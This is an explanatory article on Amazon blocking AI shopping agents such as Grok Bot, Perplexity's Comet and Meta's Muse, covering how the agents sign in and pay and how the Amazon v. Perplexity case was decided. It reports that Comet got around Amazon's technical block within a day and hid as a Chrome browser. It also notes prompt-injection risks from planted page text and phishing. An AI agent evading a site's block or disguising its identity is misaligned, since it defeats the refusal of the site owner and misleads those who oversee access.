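# Amazon's block on Grok Bot and Elon Musk's talk of a rival store

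## Grok Bot, and how a store can refuse an AI shopper

In October 2026, users of Grok Bot, an AI agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, reported that Amazon was refusing orders the bot had placed for them. Musk replied that the bot would shop elsewhere, then wrote that "maybe" his side should start a competitor to Amazon. The dispute is over whether an online store has to serve customers who use software to buy for them. Amazon had already sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over the assistant built into its Comet browser, and in September 2026 it had blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent.

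### Shopping agents

A shopping agent is AI software that finds products and places orders for a person, often through that person's own store account. The business growing around this software is called agentic commerce, which Fortune (2026) describes as the use of bots with tools to search, shop and pay on their users' behalf.

A chatbot that recommends products only produces text, perhaps with links, and the person then visits the store and buys in the usual way. A crawler fetches pages in bulk and copies them for a search index, a price comparison or a set of training data. It normally has no customer account and buys nothing. A shopping agent may load only a few dozen pages, but it does so while logged in and can spend the customer's money.

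An AI shopping agent brings a store a sale from a real customer, but there may be no person looking at the page. A store that sells advertising beside its search results then loses the viewers its advertisers pay to reach. Stores also run their own assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, so the dispute is mostly about agents that belong to someone else.

### What Grok Bot is

Grok Bot comes from xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023 and that has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. The company was calling itself SpaceXAI when Grok Bot came out. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk said in October the name would change to SpaceXSI. The company's documents now carry both names.

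Grok Bot's beta version opened on August 11, 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) gives examples from office work, in which one bot updated customer records after sales calls and another processed invoices that arrived by email. Buying things online takes much the same abilities. Each user gets a cloud computer with a web browser, a command line and file storage, and the bot keeps working there after the user closes their laptop. It uses websites by clicking and typing, including those that offer no programming interface for outside software. A store therefore doesn't need to build anything for Grok Bot, or agree to anything, before the bot can place an order.

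According to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, a bot starts with no access and acts only with the accounts its user signs it into. (Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, joined SpaceX's AI business three days after the launch, and Grok Bot uses Cursor's account system.) The user can connect services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar, or have the bot sign in to a website through the browser. A user can run several bots, each with its own role, but they all share one computer. A login made for one bot is open to the others, according to SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps*.

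SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* says that the bot remembers stable preferences and summaries of earlier work, and that all of a user's bots share a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone. The user cannot choose which AI model the bot uses, and the app does not show it. Since October that model may come from a rival such as Anthropic, so a customer who sends Grok Bot to a store does not know which company's model is reading the store's pages.

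Grok Bot has no subscription of its own. At first it came only with three of the more expensive plans, SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Ten days later, SpaceXAI added it to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the remaining Cursor Teams plans (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026). By late November, new customers were buying a combined subscription to Grok, Cursor and the social network X. SpaceXAI's *Pricing* lists Grok Bot in the Premium, Super and Ultra tiers, which cost $30, $100 and $200 a month before tax, but not in the free tier or the $8 Plus tier.

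Subscribers get a weekly allowance of computing work, which Grok Bot shares with the Grok chat app and Cursor. Cursor's *Plans and billing* explains that use beyond the allowance comes out of prepaid credit. A long search through a store's catalogue therefore uses up some of the user's allowance or credit, even if the store refuses the order at the end. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) put the number of paid weekly users at 800,000 in early November.

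### One order, step by step

Suppose a customer with an account at a large online store tells Grok Bot to order a new water jug filter for no more than $40. At this point the store sees nothing, and the bot has the instruction and whatever it has stored about the customer. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises users to state purchase limits in the request, including where the bot must stop and ask.

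The bot then opens the store's website and signs in as the customer. It looks for a login first in Vault, where the app saves passwords and cards, and then in a connected password manager such as 1Password. If it finds neither, it asks the customer to fill in a secure form. In each case the software enters the password into the page without showing it to the AI model. If the store emails a one-time code, the bot can fetch it from a connected mailbox. The bot hands the screen over to the customer for a passkey, an approval on another device, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) that it fails to complete.

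To the store, this is a correct login to a genuine account, though it may come from a data center rather than the customer's home. The browser keeps the session open between tasks, so the bot can usually return without signing in again until the session expires or the customer signs out. Even if the model never saw the password, it can typically use the open session to read past orders and saved addresses, and to place new orders.

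During the search, the store records queries, product views and an item in the basket, all under the customer's name. It can tell that software is doing the choosing only if the agent identifies itself or the store can infer it. The bot reads prices, reviews, delivery dates and any other text on the page, which could include instructions planted in the hope that an agent will follow them. Grok Bot's Auto Review safeguard checks each action before it runs and does not count text from a web page as a request from the user. Auto Review is itself an AI model, and SpaceXSI tells users to keep other limits in place alongside it.

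The bot can pay in several ways. If the store already has a card on file, the bot only has to press the order button and doesn't need the full card number. Otherwise it can use a card from Vault, a card that the customer types into a secure form, or a connected wallet. Vault protects cards less strongly than passwords. In the Grok Bot app, the bot can see the card's number and security code because it has to type them at checkout, and it does so without asking for separate approval each time. SpaceXSI advises customers who want to approve every payment not to save the card. Customers can also write a rule that makes the bot ask before any purchase.

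A wallet can reduce the exposure. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, gives an agent a single-use card number after the customer approves the spending. In all of these cases, the store receives a card payment and a delivery address. The customer has usually saved that address in the account long before, and the bot can read it on the checkout page. If the bank asks to verify the card, the customer has to take over again.

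Once the order goes through, the store shows a confirmation page and emails the address on the account. The bot reads the page, and it can also read the email if the customer has connected their mailbox. The store's records list the customer as the buyer. Unless the bot has identified itself, the order may contain no sign that a program placed it.

The agent may order the wrong size of filter. Fortune (2026), reporting on a payment scheme from Visa and OpenAI, said banks and retailers worry that the agent will buy the wrong item, that the customer will overspend, or that the customer will deny having authorized the purchase. Returns normally go to the store, whoever made the mistake, and Google tells users of its own automated checkout to contact the merchant if the wrong item arrives. Responsibility for Grok Bot's mistakes is less clear. According to RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre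 Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), Musk promised that the company would cover a mistaken purchase but gave no details, while the company's written policy makes the user responsible. Either way, the store handles the return, even though it had no say in which agent the customer used.

### The means of refusal

A store that does not want orders from AI shoppers can begin with a robots.txt file, a short public text file that lists the pages a website asks automated visitors to leave alone. The requests can apply to all such visitors or to particular ones by name. Website owners have used these files since the 1990s, mainly to steer search engines. The file puts the store's wishes on record, but it works only if the software's operator chooses to honor it. It cannot stop a page from loading, and under RFC 9309, the 2022 internet standard that defines it, its rules are not a form of access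 authorization. It also suits shopping agents poorly because it was designed for crawlers, and an agent's maker can argue that a visit requested by a customer is not crawling.

Contract terms go further, because the customer has accepted them. Amazon's Conditions of Use, which bind its shoppers, define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or company, as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. An agent must identify itself in every request it sends to the site, and must stay away once Amazon has asked it to stop. ConductAtlas, which analyzes contract terms, advises companies that run agents on Amazon to check that the agents identify themselves this way, and to confirm that they are not using tools to get around CAPTCHAs. Amazon puts similar duties on the merchants who sell through its site, in a separate Agent Policy that PPC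 Land dates to March 2026.

Terms like these give a store grounds to cancel an order, close an account or sue for breach of contract, but they do not by themselves keep an agent out. They are easiest to enforce against the customer, who agreed to them but is the person a store least wants to punish. The agent's maker may never have agreed to them, so whether they bind it is arguable. A rule that agents must identify themselves is also limited, because it helps the store only with agents that comply.

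A store can interrupt a session with a warning page telling whoever is using the account that it does not allow outside agents. The page may ask the customer to confirm or to continue in person. An agent might pass the message on, or the customer might read it and finish the order by hand. The page does little to stop an agent unless the store also blocks it, but it makes it harder for the other side to claim later that it did not know about the objection. Under terms like Amazon's, a clear request to stop also ends whatever permission the agent had. A notice shown to one customer is weaker evidence against the agent's maker than a letter sent to that company.

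Technical blocking is the only method that takes effect immediately and without anyone's cooperation. The store can refuse the connection, end the session, demand a fresh login, present a CAPTCHA or decline the order at checkout. SpaceXSI warns its users that some sites turn away traffic from cloud computers, and that sites may block automation or ask for human confirmation. It says the bot should hand such steps to the user and not bypass them.

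To block an agent, though, a store must first recognize it. Unless the software identifies itself honestly, the store has to rely on clues such as the network the visit comes from and the pattern of activity. A strict filter will block some human customers, including people who use assistive software or a company network, while a loose one will let agents through. Mistakes do more harm than they do with crawlers, because the visitor turned away is signed in and trying to pay. Blocking an agent also doesn't settle whether it had a legal right to be there.

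A store's remaining option is to sue. In the United States, it can do so for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that penalizes accessing a computer without authorization. The hard question is whose authorization counts when the customer allows the access and the store forbids it. A federal appeals court considered a similar question in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company had entered Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. The court held that breaking a website's terms of use did not alone violate the Act. But once Facebook had sent a letter telling the company to stop, the users' permission was no longer enough, and continuing was unlawful. The ruling gives stores a reason to send explicit demands before they sue.

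A judge can award damages or forbid the access, and can forbid it early in a case through a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the court decides. None of the other methods can force an agent's maker to change its product. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and an injunction ordinarily binds only the defendant and those acting with it, so an order against Perplexity would not by itself require SpaceX to do anything.

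## Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta, November 2025 to September 2026

Amazon had tried nearly all of these methods on Perplexity before it blocked Muse or Grok Bot. The two companies first fell out in November 2024 over Buy with Pro, a Perplexity shopping feature. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that Perplexity had been placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, some of them Prime accounts. This broke the Prime terms, and customers risked trouble with returns because the orders were not on their own accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until it reached terms with Amazon.

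Perplexity brought the agents back in July 2025 with Comet, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month. This time the assistant shopped through the customer's own Amazon account. Amazon noticed this in early August and asked Perplexity to make the assistant identify itself. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, Amazon added a technical block, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon then went to court.

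The argument over identification concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with every request to identify itself to the website. Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome, according to Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) quotes. Amazon said that other browsers with AI agents use their own strings. Comet runs on Chromium, the code that also underlies Chrome, so a Chrome string does not prove an intent to deceive. But it made the assistant look to Amazon like a person shopping in Chrome. In the later appeal, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith noted that the companies still disagreed over whether Perplexity had knowingly altered the string after the August block.

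### The demand letter and the lawsuit

Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. Perplexity nevertheless made Comet free to everyone on October 2. Kaba sent the formal demand on Friday, October 31, and gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday to comply. The letter cited *Power Ventures*, the 2016 case in which Facebook's written demand overrode its users' permission.

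Kaba mainly argued that a store must be able to identify agents before it can monitor them or restrict harmful ones. The letter then listed the harms. Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method. For instance, it did not offer to add an item to a delivery the customer already had coming. The customer might also never see important product information. Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Security researchers had also reported that phishing emails and malicious links could turn Comet against its own user. Amazon's staff had spent time tracing Comet and building defenses, and had to start again when Perplexity got past them.

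In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. It said such services should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate." Amazon thus treats Comet as a middleman between the store and the customer, while Perplexity sees it as the customer's own software, which needs no more permission from a store than any other browser. Most of the legal dispute follows from this disagreement.

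The requests in the letter and the statement also differ. In the letter, Kaba demanded that Comet's assistant identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents. According to the statement, Amazon had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. The difference may matter little in practice because, as Smith pointed out, a distinct user-agent string would have let Amazon block the assistant.

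Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. In its complaint, Amazon described Perplexity as an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's demand bullying and replied that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

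### The crawler blocks

Later that month, Amazon also asked two more of OpenAI's bots to stay off its site by adding them to its robots.txt file. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI's ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reported the change on November 21. The bots were ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and OAI-SearchBot, which supplies OpenAI's search engine. Amazon had previously listed GPTBot, which gathers text for training OpenAI's models. In August, it had added six other AI crawlers, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, spotted both the August and November additions.

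The November additions applied to the software behind ChatGPT's live answers as well as to the collection of product pages for training data. OpenAI's economists estimated that this software was helping with about 50 million shopping-related queries a day. If OpenAI honored the file, ChatGPT could no longer check a price on Amazon's site when a user asked. But the bots could ignore the file, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes. The rules also didn't affect Comet, which visited the store as an ordinary browser with a customer signed in.

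### Who "accesses" the store?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. To win under the federal Act, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, rather than on whether the customer's permission or Amazon's counted.

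Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer. When the customer asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it, as any browser would. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next step and send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The browser carries out the instruction and sends Amazon a new request from the customer's computer, so Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's.

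Perplexity argued that it never contacted Amazon's computers and so could not have accessed them. It relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court treated access as entering a computer system or a part of one. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, arguing that Apple does not enter a store when Safari fills in a shopper's address and card details. It added that the assistant is software with no intentions of its own, so any intent behind a purchase belongs to the customer.

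Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to buy. Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper," and the assistant's decisions came from Perplexity's servers. Amazon argued that it made no difference that the last connection ran through the customer's computer. It cited *Power Ventures*, in which the defendant had also acted at the request of Facebook's users and was still liable.

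Both arguments are accurate accounts of the same events. Perplexity's depends on which computer made the connection, and Amazon's depends on who made the choices. Judges had seldom needed to separate these questions in the cases about people or simple programs. When a customer tells Comet to buy a water filter, the customer makes one decision and the assistant may then make dozens, all from the customer's own computer.

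### The March 2026 injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. To get one, a party must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an order. Chesney had indicated in an earlier tentative ruling that the matter was a close call.

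In the written order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." Following *Power Ventures*, she held that a customer's consent could not override Amazon's express refusal. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had previously applied that rule to AI agents. Amazon easily met the $5,000 threshold because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

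The rest of her reasoning depended largely on that first finding. Perplexity had made clear that it would continue unless a court stopped it, and Chesney treated continued unauthorized access as irreparable harm. Perplexity said an injunction would make it lose its early lead in AI shopping and the millions it had invested in Comet. She answered that Comet could still be used anywhere on the web outside Amazon's password-protected accounts, and that the law gives little protection against losses from stopping illegal conduct. On the public interest, she gave more weight to keeping intruders out of computers than to Perplexity's argument about consumer choice.

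PPC Land reports that the order barred Perplexity from using Comet's agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site, and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose. Perplexity would also have had to destroy the customer data it obtained this way. Perplexity had asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong, but she required none.

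The order never took effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days to give Perplexity time to go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Perplexity appealed the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the appeals court had put the order on hold until it decided the appeal.

Kieran McCarthy, a guest writer on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to AI agents. He repeated the comment in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), adding that the appeals court seemed to agree. The appeals judges wrote nothing that harsh, but they did find an error in the first step of Chesney's analysis, the finding that Perplexity itself was accessing the accounts.

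### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

A panel of three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on June 11. One judge was concerned that upholding the injunction could have "unintended consequences," according to Rachel Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026). The panel set the injunction aside on August 4 and sent the case back to Chesney. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

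Smith, writing for the panel, began with the wording of the Act, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That word covers people and companies, but the assistant is legally a tool, however advanced, so somebody else must be doing the accessing. The panel then applied the *Van Buren* definition and concluded that Perplexity was not using the tool to enter Amazon's computers, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry. The customer therefore accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

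The panel thought neither side's main precedent fit well. In *Power Ventures*, the same court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether that access was authorized. Perplexity had cited *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), which involved a browser extension that recorded what Facebook showed to users who had installed it. A district judge found no access in the part of that case about passive collection, but the panel did not treat the case as an exact match because Comet's assistant also clicks and navigates.

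The panel found more support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favor of the accused. Congress wrote the Act to stop hacking. It is mainly a criminal statute, and its words must mean the same thing in civil suits. Under Amazon's reading, a customer who asked Comet to buy something could in theory be guilty of aiding or conspiring in Perplexity's break-in. The panel doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

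This last argument is persuasive as a reason for caution, but the step before it is more open to dispute. Calling the assistant a tool leaves open whose tool it is, and a company whose servers determine each click has considerable control over what happens in the store. The panel said it was not deciding whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant so that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers.

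Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. The state's definition of access may be broader, and includes causing input to a computer, but a person must still do or cause the accessing. The panel again decided that this person was the customer.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. It largely repeated the reasons in Kaba's letter. They accepted that losing customers' goodwill can be irreparable, but found weak support for the claim that Amazon faced such a loss. They considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract injury, and thought customers who had chosen to use Comet might well blame Comet for it. Perplexity said that Amazon's own expert had been unable to fully reproduce the security risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks the expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's.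 An injunction would have kept Perplexity from fully operating a product on which it had spent large sums and, in the panel's words, would "impair consumer choice."

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the decision and said it was right about both the law and the technology. EFF was not a neutral observer, since it had filed a brief in the case and the panel had quoted that brief's description of how Comet communicates with websites.

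Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case en banc, before a larger group of its judges. EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On* dates the petition to August 18. According to Mealey's' *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, and that its ruling should not be allowed to "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law. The standard matters because an appeals court is not supposed to reverse a preliminary injunction just because it disagrees with a close call, but only if the judge abused her discretion, for example by using the wrong legal rule or applying the right one illogically.

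The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The refusal did not add to the panel's reasoning, but it left the opinion as precedent for federal courts in nine western states, including California and Amazon's home state of Washington. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

### What the ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far, but it did not decide the lawsuit. Amazon can still try to show that Perplexity has more control over the assistant than the first record suggested. In May, before the appeals court ruled, Amy Miller (2026) reported in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* that Chesney had set the trial for September 27, 2027.

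The panel also did not rule on authorization. Because it found no access, it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission can override a store's refusal. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to a company that does access someone else's computers, and a written demand to stop still counts against that company.

The appeal did not include a contract claim. Smith described Amazon's complaint as alleging violations of the two computer laws, and wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through the terms its users accept. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms limit agents to the public parts of the site, so an assistant that signs in to a customer's account breaks them even if it identifies itself as an agent. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI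 Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service. However, the footnote refers to terms for users and does not settle whether Amazon could enforce them against Perplexity. The panel also declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

No one asked the judges whether a store may block an agent by technical means. Amazon sued over what Perplexity had done, and the opinion does not require Amazon to serve Comet's assistant. But Amazon has lost a strong legal threat to back up its block, at least against agents built like Comet. In 2025 Kaba could warn that evading Amazon's defenses after a clear refusal violated federal law. Under the August ruling, a company that has not accessed the store's computers does not violate the Act by helping its customers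 get past a block, although it may have broken some other law.

### The Muse block

Amazon blocked Muse on Sunday, September 20, ten days after the court refused to rehear the Perplexity case. Todd Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the Amazon site from the assistant entirely. Meta had turned down such requests, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

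Amazon began showing a pop-up message to people using Muse on its site. The message, quoted in The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026), said that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use and that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions. Amazon was relying on its contract with customers, the one means of control that the Ninth Circuit had expressly said its ruling did not impair.

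The block may reflect Amazon's existing practice more than its loss in court. Amazon blocked Comet months before it sued anyone, after Perplexity refused to make the assistant identify itself. It did much the same with Muse, asking Meta to stay away and then blocking the agent when it did not. Still, the timing fits a response to the court loss, and by then a new suit under the anti-hacking law would have been unlikely to succeed.

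Amazon's complaints also resembled its earlier ones. It said Meta had not told it that Muse would be using the store, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. It also said Muse appeared to be capturing customers' credentials, which it described as a privacy and security concern. Amazon's public comment began with the same words as its statement about Comet ten months earlier.

Meta responds that Muse cannot see a user's passwords or payment details, which it also said when it launched the agent earlier that month. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* describes a design in which each user's agent runs on its own cloud machine, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. That machine also stores the login details for connected services. A separate program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user for permission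 when it determines that this is needed. Techlicious adds that Muse can sign in to a website or pay through Stripe's Link wallet without seeing the credentials. Users get a notification before anything sensitive happens, and Meta says it keeps a full record of what the agent did.

Amazon's complaint and Meta's reply can both be true. Meta's assurance is about what the AI model can see. If by "capturing" Amazon means collecting and keeping passwords, it is worried about where they end up, and Meta says they end up on a machine in its cloud. A store may reasonably object to that even if the model never reads the passwords, though customers may be content to store them with Meta, as many already do with a password manager. The design should make it harder for a malicious web page to trick Muse into revealing a password, because the model doesn't have it. As with Grok Bot, the design gives less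 protection once the agent has signed in.

These assurances also do not address Amazon's other two complaints. Protecting a password does not alert a store to an agent's visit, and Meta could have given notice or labeled Muse's requests without changing how it stores credentials. Meta would then have faced the same problem as Perplexity, since a labeled agent is easy to block. Even without a label, Muse may have been easier to recognize than Comet, because its visits start from a cloud machine, while Comet's come from the customer's own computer.

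The cloud machine also makes it uncertain how far the August ruling would protect Meta. The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Luis Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reads the decision as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. With Muse, a computer that Meta provides opens the page and presses the button. Amazon could argue that this is plainly entry, and that *Power Ventures* applies once Meta has refused a request to leave. Meta could reply that the customer is still the one accessing the store, through a computer Meta has lent them, and that the panel's concern about turning shoppers into criminals applies equally wherever the computer is.

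The same uncertainty applies to Grok Bot, which also works from a cloud computer and whose users reported refusals from Amazon the following month. Amazon may also block Google's and OpenAI's agents, which it plans to do according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

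## The blocked orders and what Musk said, October 2026

The first reports that Amazon was blocking Grok Bot came on or about October 15, 2026, less than four weeks after the Muse block. An X user posted a screenshot of a failed purchase. The fullest account is in Chinese, in 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* ("Amazon, the strictest father of agents", 2026). The user had asked Grok Bot to buy something, and Amazon interrupted with a warning that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent broke the terms the user had accepted. According to the article, the bot could not get into Amazon's site at all after that.

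凤凰网 reported in Chinese that Musk told the user to have the bot buy from another site, where it could also find cheaper goods. An X user who summarized the advice in English soon afterwards mentioned buying elsewhere but not the lower prices, so the Chinese report is the only source for that claim.

The article dates the screenshot October 15 but doesn't give a time. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in October, so it may still have been the afternoon or evening of October 14 in the United States. Either way, less than a day passed between the screenshot and Musk's remark about a rival store.

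The advice is practical for something like a water filter, which many stores sell. It also treated Amazon's refusal as settled. In his reported posts, Musk did not threaten to sue, dispute Amazon's right to refuse, or promise a version of Grok Bot that would get past the block the way Amazon says Perplexity's updated browser did in 2025.

Musk had already reacted once to the wider argument about Amazon and agents. 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a report by the financial news service Cailian Press, describes a post on X in which Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that Amazon's ban gave its competitors a rare opening. Musk replied, "Seriously." This reads most naturally as agreement, but it doesn't mention a store.

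A user described that night how Grok Bot had booked a flight on an airline's confusing website, given only a photograph of the user's credit card. Musk replied in a public post, about seven hours before he raised the idea of a rival, that SpaceX would "make you whole" if the bot botched a purchase or leaked the card details, and added that this had not happened yet. The company's terms make users responsible and do not mention refunds, and SpaceX had not confirmed the promise when asked about it, according to RedUSERS. Meta and OpenAI also hold users responsible for their agents' actions. The same report recounts a complaint from Shane Mac, chief executive of the software company XMTP Labs, that Grok Bot had confused two chat channels with similar names and posted his bank balance and spending where colleagues could read them. It is unclear whether Musk's promise would cover this disclosure,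 which was not a leak of card details. There was no published procedure for making a claim, and the promise would not help a customer whose order Amazon had refused.

### The returns bot and the "X Shop"

A post by X user @thecsguy led Musk to mention a rival store. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk floats an Amazon rival after Grok bots get blocked* (2026) reproduces the post in full. @thecsguy wrote that Amazon was stopping Grok bots from ordering, and that "elon's answer is just have your bot buy it somewhere else." The user explained that this mattered because "one of my grok bots only handles my amazon returns," asked whether readers would switch stores for their bot, and ended by suggesting to Musk, "Elon, i think its time for an X Shop?"

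@thecsguy wrote about a bot that handles returns and said only that they were watching the matter closely. The post did not mention a refused order, but some of the coverage turned it into a personal complaint. Sakshi Post (2026), an Indian news site, reported that Amazon was blocking the user's own bot from placing orders. 凤凰网 wrote that the user no longer knew what to do about the returns bot, which the post did not say either. Only the customer with the screenshot had described Amazon stopping a bot, but a reader of these reports could easily count two such customers.

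The returns bot shows a limit to Musk's advice. A customer can buy the next water filter from another store, but has to send an unwanted one back to the store that sold it. To return it, a bot must sign in to the customer's Amazon account and find the order. The returns bot can keep working if Amazon blocks Grok Bot only at checkout. If Amazon blocks Grok Bot from the whole site, as happened to the user with the screenshot, the bot's owner has to handle returns by hand. A new store run by Musk would not help with anything already bought from Amazon.

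### "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon"

Musk shared @thecsguy's post at 8:52 a.m. Eastern time on October 15, adding only "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon" and a thinking-face emoji.

Musk did not say who he meant by "we". SpaceX is the most likely candidate because it owns both xAI and X, but Musk also runs Tesla. He gave no date, budget or partner, and did not say what kind of business he had in mind. A competitor to Amazon could hold its own stock in warehouses, let other merchants sell through it, or just pass orders to existing stores.

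@thecsguy suggested the name "X Shop", and Musk neither repeated it nor commented on it. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor*, points out that Musk did not confirm the name and that the exchange does not establish that he has begun developing a shopping business. Mullick attributes the name to other users in the discussion, though it appears in the post that Musk shared.

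Commentators disagreed over how seriously to take the remark. 凤凰网 called it offhand and noted that no product plan existed. Cailian Press thought Musk might be considering a shopping platform or might only be taunting Amazon. A week later, Duprey (2026), in *Is Elon Musk About to Create the Next Amazon?*, allowed that it might be hyperbole. Another user had raised the idea of a store, and Musk went along with it in one sentence. He had earlier responded to the same problem by recommending existing stores. These circumstances favor a cautious reading, in which the remark is not evidence of a project under way but does not rule one out.

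Answers from Grok's own account on X cannot settle whether Musk is planning a store. Its replies to users can look official because they appear in public under the product's name. But Grok is a language model that generates answers from its training and whatever posts and articles it can find, which may be the same news reports the questioner has just read. Nobody at SpaceX has to approve the answers before they are posted. If Grok denies that a plan exists, it may only have failed to find one, and if it describes a plan, it may be repeating speculation or making something up. A statement from a named executive or a company filing would be much better evidence.

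### How good is the evidence of a block?

The public evidence that Amazon blocked Grok Bot consists of one user's screenshot, press descriptions of a warning message, and Musk's replies. The screenshot is the most direct evidence because the person who posted it was trying to buy something at the time, but it shows only one customer's experience, and screenshots are easy to fake.

The warning gives the claim some support. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported on October 15, in *Elon Musk, Amazon'a rakip bir girişim başlatma fikrini gündeme getirdi*, that users who tried to order through Grok Bot saw a message about an "unauthorized" AI agent. In Anadolu's translation, the message warns that the agent's continued access violates the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers have accepted. 凤凰网 describes the screenshot in nearly the same terms.

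The wording also closely matches the pop-up Amazon showed to Muse users in September. A forger could have copied it from coverage of that dispute, but the simpler explanation is that Amazon reused its message. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon could not have used its robots.txt file against Muse, because the agent gave no name to list there. The same would be true of Grok Bot if it does not identify itself to the sites it visits.

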